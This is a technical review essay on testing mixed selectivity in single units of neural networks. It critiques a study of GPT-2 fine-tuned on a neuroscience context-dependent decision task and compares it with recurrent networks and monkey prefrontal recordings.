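This equation has eight coefficients for eight conditions, so it can describe any pattern of average activities. A unit with linear mixed selectivity has at least two nonzero coefficients among b1, b2 and b3, and coefficients of zero for all the products. The researcher can check whether the products improve predictions on held-out trials, as Tye and colleagues propose, or use an analysis of variance, which compares the variation due to each term with the noise between trials.

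Decoding two variables from a neuron does not show whether their effects add or interact, but an analysis of variance can test this. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* used one to test how neurons responded to an offer's value and side. It classed neurons with significant effects of both variables as linear mixed, and those with a significant interaction as nonlinear. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* used the same kind of test for location and reward, and found little evidence of interactions. In most of the neurons that carried both variables, the effects simply added.

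Adding choice to the regression does not show whether the choice unit is pure or mixed. On correct trials, choice is an exact combination of m, k, cm and ck, which are already in the equation, so many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Error trials distinguish between these sets because choice then differs from that combination, but a well-trained model makes few errors.

The test works best with equal numbers of trials in all eight conditions. The terms of the equation are then uncorrelated, so each coefficient can be estimated independently of the others. If rightward motion were more common in the motion context, an effect of context could be mistaken for an effect of motion. Researchers can easily balance the conditions with text prompts because they can generate as many as they need.

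A good design can also rule out the response as an explanation. Taylor and Xu scanned participants who viewed pictures from eight categories and watched for either an object from the wrong category or an immediate repetition of the same picture. Most blocks contained neither, but participants had to stay ready for them. Taylor and Xu discarded the blocks that called for a response and analyzed the rest, which were visually identical in the two tasks. They still found moderate evidence of interactions between task and category in patterns of brain activity. The scans do not resolve single neurons, but the same design would work for single units.

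### Testing hundreds of units

Decoding four variables from each of GPT-2's 768 coordinates takes 3,072 tests. If none of the coordinates carried any information about the variables and the tests were independent, about 154 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. About 11 coordinates would be significant for two or more variables and would appear to have mixed selectivity.

The strictest common correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With N shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so a corrected shuffle test here would need more than 60,000 shuffles per variable and unit. A less strict alternative limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Meshulam and colleagues set this limit at 1% when they compared brain regions.

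Even when units are genuinely mixed, the overlap may be due to chance. If 30% of units carry context and 40% carry motion sign, and the two are unrelated, then 12% will carry both. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* compared the observed overlap with this kind of prediction for several task variables. Units that encoded two or more variables were much more common than they would be if each unit specialized in one, but about as common as independent selectivity would predict. In such a population, many units are mixed, but particular variables don't tend to occur together.

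### Control tasks

Shuffling labels trial by trial shows how accurate a decoder is when the labels are unrelated to the unit's activity, but not how easily it could learn an arbitrary rule. To test this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. The paper defines "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a neuron.

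The real task was to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on this task and 71.2% accurate on the control, a difference of 26 percentage points. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe was practically no more accurate on the real task, and its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

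With only eight task conditions, a cutoff on one unit's activity can fit even meaningless labels above chance. Suppose a unit has a different, stable activity in each condition. There are 70 ways to label four conditions A and the other four B, most of them meaningless. The best cutoff averages 75% accuracy across all 70 and never scores below 62.5%. Cross-validation does not lower these numbers, because every condition occurs in both the training and the test trials. Shuffling the labels trial by trial hides the problem because it brings accuracy down to 50%. If motion sign decodes from such a unit at 75%, the unit does distinguish the conditions, but it separates motion sign no better than it separates an average labeling.

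A control with random labels does not solve the problem of correlated variables. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats a large difference from the control as a sign that the network represents the property. That inference fails for the choice unit, which carries nothing about motion beyond the choice. If each trial gets a random label, the control accuracy is 50%, while the accuracy for motion sign is 75%.

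A better control keeps the correlation but removes any other link between the hidden states and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predicted success or failure from hidden states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates varied by position, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

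In the motion-or-color task, the equivalent is to shuffle motion sign among trials with the same choice. Three quarters of the trials with the choice "right" have rightward motion both before and after the shuffle. The choice unit scores 75% on both the real and shuffled labels, so it shows no information about motion beyond what the choice implies.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied controls of this kind to 25 recent language models, probing for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and for grammatical features such as tense. In the early layers, a linear probe identified the base form with 80% to 100% accuracy, but its accuracy on random labels was nearly the same. For grammatical features, the probe was similarly accurate, and its accuracy was 40 to 60 points higher than on random labels. The high accuracies alone would have made the two properties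 look alike, though the comparison is not entirely even because there are far more base forms than grammatical categories.

### Probes limited to one neuron

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known search for single informative units in language models, reported in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained probes that could use at most k neurons and tested them on more than 100 features of text in seven models. With k = 1, the probe is again a cutoff on one unit. They probed MLP neurons because, like Elhage and colleagues, they expected single MLP neurons to be more meaningful than single coordinates of the hidden state, which Lin examined.

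Researchers select the probe's neuron from thousands of candidates, so the selected neuron's score is partly due to chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured performance on text they had not used to select the neuron. They found neurons that responded almost only to French text or to code in one programming language.

Other neurons looked specialized only because the test was narrow. Some almost perfectly separated a compound such as "social security" from phrases containing only one of its words, but responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in the test data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score. A set of motion-or-color prompts is even narrower, so it can show how a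 unit combines the variables of this task but not what else the unit responds to.

If one neuron decodes a feature poorly but several (a larger k) decode it well, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be made up of simpler features that each have their own neuron. For example, three neurons for "alive", "female" and "plays soccer" would together identify living female soccer players, though each would do so poorly alone.

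### Decodable does not mean used

A decoder shows what an outside observer can learn from a unit, but the network may not use that information. For example, the linear readout described earlier solved exclusive-or with a context unit, a motion unit and a nonlinear mixed unit. If we added a fourth unit that copied the sign of the motion and gave it a readout weight of zero, a decoder could recover the sign perfectly from that unit, but the unit would have no effect on the choice.

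Ablation switches the unit off to test for such an effect. Setting the nonlinear unit of that readout to zero raises every weighted sum above the cutoff, so the answer is always "left" and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. This proves that the readout depends on the unit, but it does not show which of the unit's variables matters. Zero is also not a neutral value for this unit, because its activity in the task ranges from 2 to 10.

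Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared decoding with two interventions in a multilingual model. In most cases, they could set 200 to 400 of the 768 coordinates in its hidden state to zero without changing the model's output. They also shifted coordinates toward their average for another value of a grammatical feature, such as gender. For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting 50 coordinates produced the same word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases, while setting 50 to zero never did.

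The best coordinates for decoding were not always the ones the model used. A ranking that gave high probe accuracy with few coordinates did worse in the interventions than a simple ranking by the difference between averages. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes only partly overlaps with the information it uses.

Ablation can mislead if the same information exists elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two coordinates that both hold the variable y. A probe reads y from the first coordinate, and the researcher sets that coordinate to zero. The probe fails, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second. If the network uses the second coordinate, its performance does not change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it does not need y. If the network uses the first, its performance collapses even though y is still present in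 the second.

In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, Jiang removed the direction that a probe had found and trained a new probe, which matched the original accuracy in every case. He then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Removing all of these directions lowered the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 3%. In one model, removing only the first direction had lowered accuracy by 0.02%.

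This method can also miss variables that are mixed nonlinearly. If one coordinate holds context and another holds the product of context and motion sign, no linear probe can read motion sign from the two. The procedure would then delete nothing, even though a later nonlinear step could recover motion sign by multiplying the coordinates.

Conversely, steering can work where decoding fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) added vectors to the hidden states of six models to make them perform tasks such as giving the plural of a word. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the right answer could not be decoded from any intermediate layer with the model's own unembedding matrix. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of those ten. Failure to decode a variable is therefore weak evidence that it plays no role.

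Lin decoded units in the last layer of GPT-2. The hidden state there affects only the prediction of the next token, because later tokens take their information from lower layers. A last-layer unit may carry context or motion sign while the model is still processing the evidence, but changing it at that point cannot change the choice at the end of the prompt.

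## What happened when GPT-2 was fine-tuned on a decision task from neuroscience?

Lin presented this study in 2024 at a workshop on language models and cognition at ICML, a machine learning conference. It is an early result on a small model that was then five years old. Lin mainly wanted to find out whether a fine-tuned model solves an unfamiliar task with what it learned from ordinary text or develops a new solution. Mixed selectivity was a side observation, reported in one sentence of the results.

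### The trials as text

Each prompt opens with "Context cue is presented:", followed by the context (motion or color) and the sentence "A delay occurs." The words "Now sensory evidence is presented:" introduce four numbers, labeled "motion left", "motion right", "color green" and "color red". The prompt ends with "The decision is: choose", and the model has to add "left" or "right".

The numbers depend on two hidden quantities, motion coherence (coh_m) and color coherence (coh_c). The sign of a coherence gives the side that the evidence favors, with positive values for right, and its size gives the strength of the evidence:

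motion left = (1 − coh_m) / 2, motion right = (1 + coh_m) / 2

color green = (1 − coh_c) / 2, color red = (1 + coh_c) / 2

Lin drew both coherences uniformly at random between −B and B, where B is a bound chosen in advance.

In a trial with a motion coherence of 0.4 and a color coherence of −0.2, the motion numbers are (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right. The color numbers are 0.6 for green and 0.4 for red. The motion-cue and color-cue prompts for this trial differ in a single word. If the cue is motion, the answer is "right" because 0.7 is larger than 0.3. If the cue is color, the answer is "left" because the green number is larger and green means left.

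This version is easier than the monkeys' task in one respect, because the numbers in a prompt are exact, whereas moving dots are noisy and a monkey can misjudge weak evidence. Each pair of numbers also adds up to 1, so the second number is redundant. If the "motion left" value is below 0.5, the motion favors the right. Since every number starts with "0.", the next digit shows the side except in exact ties, with 0 to 4 meaning right and 5 to 9 meaning left. A model could therefore solve the task by reading the cue and one digit, although Lin describes it as a comparison of numerical values. Nobody has checked whether GPT-2 does this.

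### Training and accuracy

Lin fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on between 100 and 10,000 sample trials, with three random seeds and a range of training settings, and tested each version on 2,000 newly generated prompts. The main results come from a version trained for 12 passes over 8,000 samples, with a bound of 0.9.

Accuracy rose with the number of samples. It was also higher with smaller bounds, which keep the numbers close to 0.5, although a monkey would find such trials harder. Lin attributes the benefit of smaller bounds to repetition, because a narrower range of numbers makes the same prompt more likely to occur several times during training.

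Because of the repetition, the model may have memorized prompts instead of learning the rule. Lin points out, however, that models with high accuracy on the training data also had high accuracy on prompts generated with other bounds. This is only partly convincing, because a smaller bound, unlike a larger one, produces no numbers outside the training range.

A model that memorized its training prompts and guessed on the rest would score roughly 69% on newly sampled prompts. Lin does not give the number of decimals, but a constant length of 47 tokens is consistent with at most two. With two decimals and a bound of 0.9, each pair of numbers can take 91 values, so there are 2 × 91 × 91 = 16,562 possible prompts. About 38% of them would appear at least once among 8,000 random samples. Accuracy well above 69% would require a more general strategy, but always following motion would already give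 75%. Accuracy on trials where motion and color conflict would therefore be the most informative, but Lin reports only overall accuracy.

### When each variable becomes decodable

During the test, Lin recorded the last layer's 768-coordinate hidden state at each of the 47 tokens. Lin then trained separate decoders at each token to identify context, motion sign, color sign and choice, before and after fine-tuning. Lin used five-fold cross-validation on 2,000 prompts, training each decoder on 1,600 and testing it on the other 400.

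After fine-tuning, a single unit's activation can encode several task variables at once, according to Lin. The decoders also extracted more decision-relevant information at later tokens.

The order of the prompt alone would produce part of this increase. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, attention in a model like GPT-2 reaches only earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. No unit can carry color sign at the motion numbers because the color numbers come later in the prompt. Color sign also can't be predicted from the earlier text, because the context and the two coherences vary independently.

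The template comes to 47 tokens if each number takes three: the zero, the decimal point and the remaining digits. On this count, the context word is token 6, the digits of the first motion number are token 23, and those of the first color number are token 35. These positions set the highest accuracy that any decoder could be expected to reach:

| Tokens | Context | Motion sign | Color sign | Choice |
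|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6–22 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 23–34 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 35–47 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

From token 23, motion sign alone accounts for the 75% for choice.

High accuracy in decoding context means little before token 23. GPT-2 normally computes the same hidden state for the same text, and up to that point there are only two texts, one for each context. Each unit therefore has only two possible values, and if these differ even slightly, a cutoff between them separates the contexts perfectly. The same should be true of most units before fine-tuning, since the original model also distinguishes the words "motion" and "color". Decoding context becomes a harder test once the numbers vary from prompt to prompt, because their effects on a unit can hide the effect of the cue.

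The hidden states differed more visibly between tokens than between conditions. Lin projected the hidden states from all prompts and tokens onto a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. Vectors were arranged on this map by their place in the prompt, with no apparent relation to context, coherence or choice. This does not contradict the decoding results, because a two-dimensional map can leave out much of the information in the vectors. It supports decoding each token separately, as Lin did, because the large differences between tokens would otherwise obscure the small ones between conditions.

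### How strong is the evidence about single units?

Lin shows decoding accuracies for one example unit in the main text and for five in the appendix, each before and after fine-tuning. Lin reports these accuracies only as curves, does not count how many of the 768 units are mixed, and gives no rule for choosing the examples. If five randomly chosen units were all mixed, we could be 95% confident that at least 55% of all units are. But if the five were chosen for their striking curves, they would show only that mixed units exist. The examples are therefore enough to show that a unit *can* encode several variables, but not whether mixing is typical.

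The captions also conflict with the appendix, since they refer to single units while the appendix describes a decoder on the whole vector. If the appendix is right, the result concerns the population and does not show that any single unit mixes variables. The captions are probably right, because a decoder on the whole vector would produce one curve per variable, not separate results for five units.

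If the decoder's accuracies for context and motion sign on balanced trials clearly added up to more than the limit of 175% for one of the plotted units, the decoder must have used more than that unit's activation.

### Choice is not independent

Lin describes the variables that a unit encodes as independent. Context, motion sign and color sign are independent of each other, but together they determine the correct choice. A unit that carries only the choice would therefore put three of the four curves above chance, and the curves for motion sign and color sign would each reach 75%.

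The fourth curve is more informative because context cannot be decoded from a unit that carries only choice. High accuracy for context at the end of the prompt would therefore point to a second signal. But a unit that carried only these two signals, and added their effects, could still put all four curves above chance. The test for a separate motion signal is to decode motion sign in the color context alone, and Lin does not report it.

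The evidence might also be decodable because of the training method. Lin joined the sample trials into one long text and trained the model to predict every next token, not just the choice. Once the model has processed "motion left 0.3", it can predict that the number after "motion right" will be 0.7, but only if its last hidden state before those digits carries the motion evidence. A decoder would therefore find the sign of the motion evidence there even if motion had no influence on the model's decisions. The same applies to color just before the "color red" digits.

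The last token of the prompt, "choose", is a better place to look for decision-related signals, because the hidden state there only has to predict "left" or "right". Context and motion sign may still be present, but the output depends on them only because they determine the choice.

### Adding or interacting

None of the reported analyses tests whether the variables interact. Lin's description would fit a unit that responds to motion only when the cue is motion, which is an interaction, but it would also fit a unit that adds an effect of context to an effect of motion sign without any interaction.

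As shown earlier, if the model answers correctly in all the conflict conditions, some last-layer coordinates must have an interaction, but the example units may not be among them. The 2,000 test prompts would provide about 250 per condition for estimating each unit's interactions.

The size of the interactions would matter more than their presence, because the network's last step, a normalization, can create small ones in every unit. In the software library that Lin used, the final hidden state has already passed through this step, which divides all 768 coordinates by their overall spread. Suppose a unit has pure selectivity before normalization, with values of −2 for left motion and 2 for right motion in both contexts, but the spread is twice as large in the motion context. If normalization leaves the unit's values in the color context unchanged, it halves those in the motion context to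 −1 and 1. The effect of motion is then 4 in the color context and 2 in the motion context, an interaction of −2.

Hidden-state coordinates also mix features to some degree by default. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, examined 12 models, including the smallest GPT-2. Single coordinates matched linguistic features better than randomly rotated axes did, but much less well than the best rotation could. A coordinate that responds to several task variables is therefore not evidence that the model has developed a special unit for combining them.

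### How many tests are there?

A complete survey would cover 768 units, four variables and 47 tokens, or 768 × 4 × 47 = 144,384 tests. At a 5% significance level, about 7,200 of these would be positive by chance even if there were no real effects. Someone looking for a unit with several good curves would therefore have many chances to find one.

The attempt to decode color sign too early is a useful control for high scores that arise by chance. At tokens 23 to 34, all 768 × 12 = 9,216 attempts should fail, so the highest accuracy among them shows how high a score can get by chance. On 400 test prompts, the standard error of a 50% accuracy is 2.5 percentage points, so the best of several thousand useless decoders could score well above 50% in a single fold. Averaging over five folds reduces this problem but does not remove it.

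### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

To see what the model owed to its earlier training, Lin also trained a GPT-2 with random starting weights on the same task. It needed 10 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The two versions in the main results differ by more than that:

| | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 8,000 | 200,000 |
| Passes through the samples | 12 | 50 |
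| Samples processed in total | 96,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Bound on coherence | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The two networks differ by a factor of 25 in samples and about 104 in samples processed, so their starting point is not the only difference between them. These ratios don't necessarily contradict the factor of 10, which may come from other versions in the search over training settings. If the numbers had two decimals, a bound of 0.7 would allow only about 10,000 different prompts, and the network trained from scratch would have processed each roughly 1,000 times. This repetition could explain some of the differences between the networks.

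Lin then switched off each attention head in turn by setting its attention weights to zero and measured accuracy again. In the fine-tuned model, accuracy dropped most when the head was in a later layer, such as layer 5, 8, 9 or 11. The same heads were important in models fine-tuned with other settings. In the network trained from scratch, accuracy dropped drastically only when heads in the first layer were switched off, and those heads attended to the numbers in the prompt.

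Lin concludes from this that the fine-tuned model relies on general language abilities, while the network trained from scratch develops a solution specific to the task. Lin infers the reliance on general language abilities from the attention patterns of the fine-tuned model's important heads, which had no obvious connection to the task and were absent from the corresponding heads in the other network.

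Those patterns are averages across prompts, which can hide the behavior that the task requires. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the motion numbers and none to the color numbers when the cue is motion, and the reverse when the cue is color. Averaged over both contexts, it gives 40% to each, so the cue appears to have no effect. Averaging each context separately would reveal the switch.

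Accuracy after an ablation has a similar weakness. A response counts as correct only if the model chooses the correct side, so an answer that is neither "left" nor "right" lowers accuracy as much as a wrong choice. Ablating a head might therefore lower accuracy only because the model needs that head to produce a valid answer. That would fit the idea of a general language ability, but it would be little evidence of how the model decides. Heads can also have multiple unrelated roles, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that at least 90% of heads in the smallest GPT-2 do.

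Being in a late layer also doesn't by itself suggest that a head has a general use. *Beyond Patching* compared 12 tasks in the same model and found that the heads and MLPs important for most of them were mainly in early layers. It used different tasks and a different measure of importance from Lin's, so Lin's interpretation could still be right. A direct test would be to switch off the same heads in the original GPT-2 and see whether it becomes worse at predicting ordinary text.

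Lin also tried to decode the model's response (left, right or invalid) from the output of each head. In the fine-tuned model, this worked better in later layers. In the network trained from scratch, it worked worst in the first layer, even though that layer mattered most in the ablations. This is probably because the first layer collects the numbers and later layers use them to make the choice. A linear decoder with perfect but separate signals for context, motion sign and color sign could identify the correct choice in only seven of the eight conditions, so a layer can supply everything the decision needs before the choice is easy to decode.

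Lin ablated whole heads, so the results cannot show whether the model uses any of the mixed units. Testing that would have required changing those units' activations and observing the model's answers.

### Limitations and later work

Lin names three limitations: the study covers only one cognitive task, the mechanism in the networks trained from scratch remains unclear, and many findings rest on qualitative observation and need new quantitative measures. The last limitation applies most directly to the example units.

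No published study appears to have repeated the single-unit analysis with a newer model. In the closest study, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) also turned a neuroscience task into text and fine-tuned open Llama and Qwen models on it. The prompts contained made-up words such as "baf", each with a correct response of "left" or "right". From time to time, all the correct responses switched without warning, so the model had to infer the current context from feedback instead of reading it from a cue.

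Fine-tuning GPT-2 raised the accuracy of decoding context from 75.0% to 86.9%. Two precautions that Zeng and Wang took with their own models would have strengthened the GPT-2 study. They trained the models to predict only the responses and outcomes, so the models were not rewarded for predicting the rest of the prompt. They also used different made-up words for training and evaluation, so the models could not rely on memorized pairs of words and responses.

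But their decoders used whole hidden states, often from many layers at once, so the results provide no evidence about single units. Zeng and Wang also left out the final layer, which Lin analyzed. They argue that its hidden state is so closely tied to the choice of the next word that it can obscure the more general computations in earlier layers.

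## How do units in recurrent networks compare when trained on the same tasks?

A recurrent network processes a trial in time steps and computes its activity at each step from the current input and its own activity one step earlier. It uses the same connections at every step, so anything it needs later must remain in that activity. In its simplest form, the list of activities h at time t is

h(t) = f(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t) + b)

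where x is the input, W and U are connection weights, b is an offset and f is each unit's nonlinear function, also called its activation function.

Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on the tasks they give animals because they can record every unit, inspect every connection and switch off any part of a network. Training rewards correct answers without specifying how to reach them. If the trained network's activity resembles the animal's, the brain may use a similar mechanism, but this remains a hypothesis because different mechanisms can produce similar activity.

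### Motion and color in the monkey's prefrontal cortex

Mante and colleagues did this for the motion-or-color task. They recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each combined several neurons. The recordings came from in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. Most were made in separate sessions, so the researchers combined them into one population afterwards, as in the study of 237 neurons described earlier.

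Single neurons typically responded to several of the four variables: the upcoming choice, the context, the motion evidence and the color evidence. Some responded to only one, but they were on a continuum with the others that included nearly every combination.

To separate the variables, the researchers fitted a linear regression to each unit i:

r_i = β_i0 + β_i1·choice + β_i2·motion + β_i3·color + β_i4·context

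Each unit has one motion coefficient, and together these coefficients define a direction in activity space. The coefficients for each of the other three variables define a direction in the same way. The researchers reduced noise by keeping only the 12 strongest patterns in the population's activity, then adjusted the four directions to be at right angles to one another.

To see why this works, suppose one unit's activity is motion plus color and another's is motion minus color. Each unit mixes the two variables, but the sum of their activities depends only on motion and the difference only on color, so the population still allows the variables to be separated. However, the regression contains no products of variables, so these axes describe only the linear part of the mixing.

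### Selecting evidence without blocking it

Motion shifted population activity along the motion axis in both contexts, and the shift was only somewhat smaller when motion was irrelevant. Strong irrelevant motion even caused a larger shift than relevant motion of medium strength, although it had almost no effect on the monkeys' choices. These results do not fit a common explanation of attention, in which the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

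Another possibility is that the motion axis turns toward the choice axis when motion matters. Single neurons would then show complex interactions between context and motion. The data gave little support for this either, because the axes pointed in nearly the same directions in both contexts. Instead, the population's position along a separate context axis changed with context.

The color signals were less clear. In one monkey they followed the same pattern as motion, but in the other the activity pattern for color closely resembled the pattern for choice, so early filtering of color remained possible in that animal.

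Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on noisy motion and color inputs, with two more inputs for context. Its output had to be +1 for one choice and −1 for the other. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings, including the strong response to irrelevant evidence. But the motion and color signals in the monkeys faded before the dots disappeared, while those in the network lasted as long as the input.

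The researchers looked for fixed points, which are activity patterns that stay the same when the evidence is switched off. In each context these points formed a line, and the position along the line stored the evidence accumulated so far. A brief pulse of evidence pushed the activity off the line, and the point where it returned to the line depended on the context.

The landing point follows a simple rule. Each context has a selection vector, and the lasting movement along the line is the dot product of this vector with the pulse: multiply matching entries and add the results. Take a network with two units whose line runs along the first unit's axis. A motion pulse is (1, 1) and a color pulse is (1, −1):

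| | Motion pulse (1, 1) | Color pulse (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Motion context, selection vector (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Color context, selection vector (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

Each pulse initially moves the activity by 1 along the line in either context. The network's dynamics then double the relevant movement and cancel the irrelevant one. The network needs nonlinear units to do this, because they make the selection vector depend on the context input. In a purely linear network, the connections would have the same effect in both contexts.

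Later work supports part of this account. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) also found that the prefrontal cortex represents both relevant and irrelevant evidence. The mechanism is less certain. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two kinds of model to monkey recordings, one in which context changed the dynamics and one in which it slightly changed the inputs. Both fitted equally well, so a small amount of early filtering may be enough after all.

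Mixed units in a trained network are also weak evidence that the network works like the brain. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021) trained a network on a similar task in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, and it reproduced the mixed selectivity of prefrontal neurons. But randomly connected recurrent networks readily produce mixed selectivity too, as Enel, Procyk and colleagues (2016) note in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*.

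### One network for 20 tasks

In 2019 a team that included one of the researchers behind the monkey recordings trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks at once. The main network had 256 units, and a separate input indicated which task to perform. The tasks tested memory, categorization and decisions, and two of them corresponded to the motion-or-color task, one for each context. The team had to present these two five times as often as the others, because otherwise the network added up both kinds of evidence regardless of context, which gives an accuracy of about 75%.

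To measure a unit's involvement in a task, the team ran the network without noise and calculated the variance of the unit's activity across all stimuli, averaged over time. This is the unit's task variance, TV. The fractional task variance compares two tasks A and B:

FTV(A, B) = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B))

It is 1 if the unit's activity varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both.

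A specialized unit by this measure can have strong nonlinear mixed selectivity. The table applies the formula to made-up units, with the motion context as task A, the color context as task B and motion sign as the only stimulus:

| Unit | Color context (left, right) | Motion context (left, right) | FTV | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure motion | 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 2, 6 | 5, 9 | 0 | 0 |
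| Nonlinear mixed | 2, 3 | 5, 10 | 0.92 | 4 |
| Active in the motion context only | 0, 0 | 2, 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Crossing | 2, 6 | 6, 2 | 0 | −8 |

The unit that is active only in the motion context looks like a specialist because its activity varies in only one task. If context is treated as a variable rather than a division between tasks, the same unit shows an interaction with context. An FTV of 0 does not prove linear mixing either, as the crossing unit shows. A unit that carries only context has no task variance, so the analysis leaves it out.

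In the main network, units formed about 15 clusters, each involved in a particular set of tasks. For the two context tasks, most units belonged to one of three groups. The first group was active mainly when the first kind of evidence mattered, the second mainly when the second kind mattered, and the third equally in both tasks. Switching off the first group made the network fail in the first context but left other decision tasks intact. Switching off the third group impaired all the decision tasks.

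This solution differs from the one in Mante and colleagues' network. The context input silenced the group for the irrelevant evidence, and the two groups also inhibited each other. The shared group still received both kinds of evidence directly, so the irrelevant evidence was not completely blocked. Networks trained on the same kind of task can therefore distribute it differently across their units.

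### Why the activation function matters

The team trained 256 versions of the network with different designs. The activation function had the largest effect on the number of clusters. More than 80% of networks with a rectifier or softplus (a smooth version of the rectifier), neither of which has an upper limit, formed more than five clusters. The other networks used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, or a version of tanh without negative values. About 80% of these networks had only two clusters, the minimum the method allowed.

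The 2019 team did not determine the reason. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, suggest that a network benefits from keeping the activity patterns for different computations at right angles, which prevents interference. If no activity can be negative, two patterns are at right angles only if no unit is active in both, as with (3, 0) and (0, 2). Units in a tanh network can have negative activity, so the network can also use (1, 1) and (1, −1), where both units are active in both patterns.

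Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in tanh networks, but these clusters did not line up with single units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla likewise had to change the axes to separate tasks in such networks (*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, 2026). But the explanation is incomplete, because the version of tanh without negative values should have favored clusters, and the 2019 team found few in networks that used it.

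### Comparing the networks with the monkeys

The 2019 team also calculated the fractional task variance from Mante and colleagues' recordings. The values had one broad peak around 0 instead of the three groups in the network, so most units were involved in both contexts.

Networks that learned the tasks one after another gave a better match. The team trained them with a method that discourages changes to connections that earlier tasks rely on. In these networks, most units took part in both contexts, and only small groups specialized. The team suggests that an adult brain may not find the best circuit for a new task because it also has to preserve what it has already learned.

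Noise could account for some of the resemblance. It adds variance in both contexts, which pulls the fractional task variance toward 0. If a unit's true variances are 4 and 0, its fractional task variance is 1. Noise that adds 4 to each variance lowers that value to (8 − 4)/(8 + 4), or about 0.33. The team reduced the noise by averaging the recordings into four conditions per context instead of 36, and used shuffled trials to check the noise that remained.

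Clusters also form in networks trained on other sets of tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained networks on five tasks about choosing between offers and consistently found a shared cluster as well as clusters specialized for one or two tasks.

### Dynamics that several tasks share

A cluster shows which units work together but not what they compute. Driscoll and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks and examined the fixed points in each phase of a trial. They use the term "dynamical motif" for a recurring arrangement of fixed points and the activity around it.

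One motif is a ring of fixed points that stores a direction. In one task, the network had to remember a direction and respond toward it. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. After the stimulus, the network used the same ring for both tasks. To test whether two tasks shared a motif, the researchers changed the task input in small steps from one task's input to the other's and tracked the fixed points. If the fixed points moved smoothly, that indicated a shared motif. A jump was less conclusive, because they might have moved smoothly along a different route between the inputs.

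Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also reused motifs, so limited capacity did not explain the sharing. In networks without negative activity, clusters of units implemented the motifs, so damage to one cluster affected only tasks that needed its motif. For example, switching off one cluster impaired tasks with a delayed response. The stimulus phase of these tasks remained nearly normal, but during the response phase the ring no longer rotated into the directions that the output reads.

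Reuse also made learning faster. In one test, the researchers trained a network on all but one task, which required comparing two stimuli by one kind of evidence and ignoring the other. They then trained only the input that identified the missing task, leaving the connections between units unchanged. The network learned the task by shifting a fixed point that it already used for the other kind of evidence. A unit can therefore acquire a role in a new task without changes to those connections.

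### When should units fall into types?

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity*, proposed that the answer depends in general on the dimensionality of the activity. They proved for a class of recurrent networks that if nearly all the variance lies in n directions, the units fall into n functional types. Random mixing appears only when the activity is high-dimensional. They confirmed this prediction in trained networks whose dimensionality they controlled and in recordings from across the mouse brain. The prediction also fits the finding by Posani and colleagues that clusters were clearest in some primary sensory areas, while the participation ratio was higher in cognitive regions.

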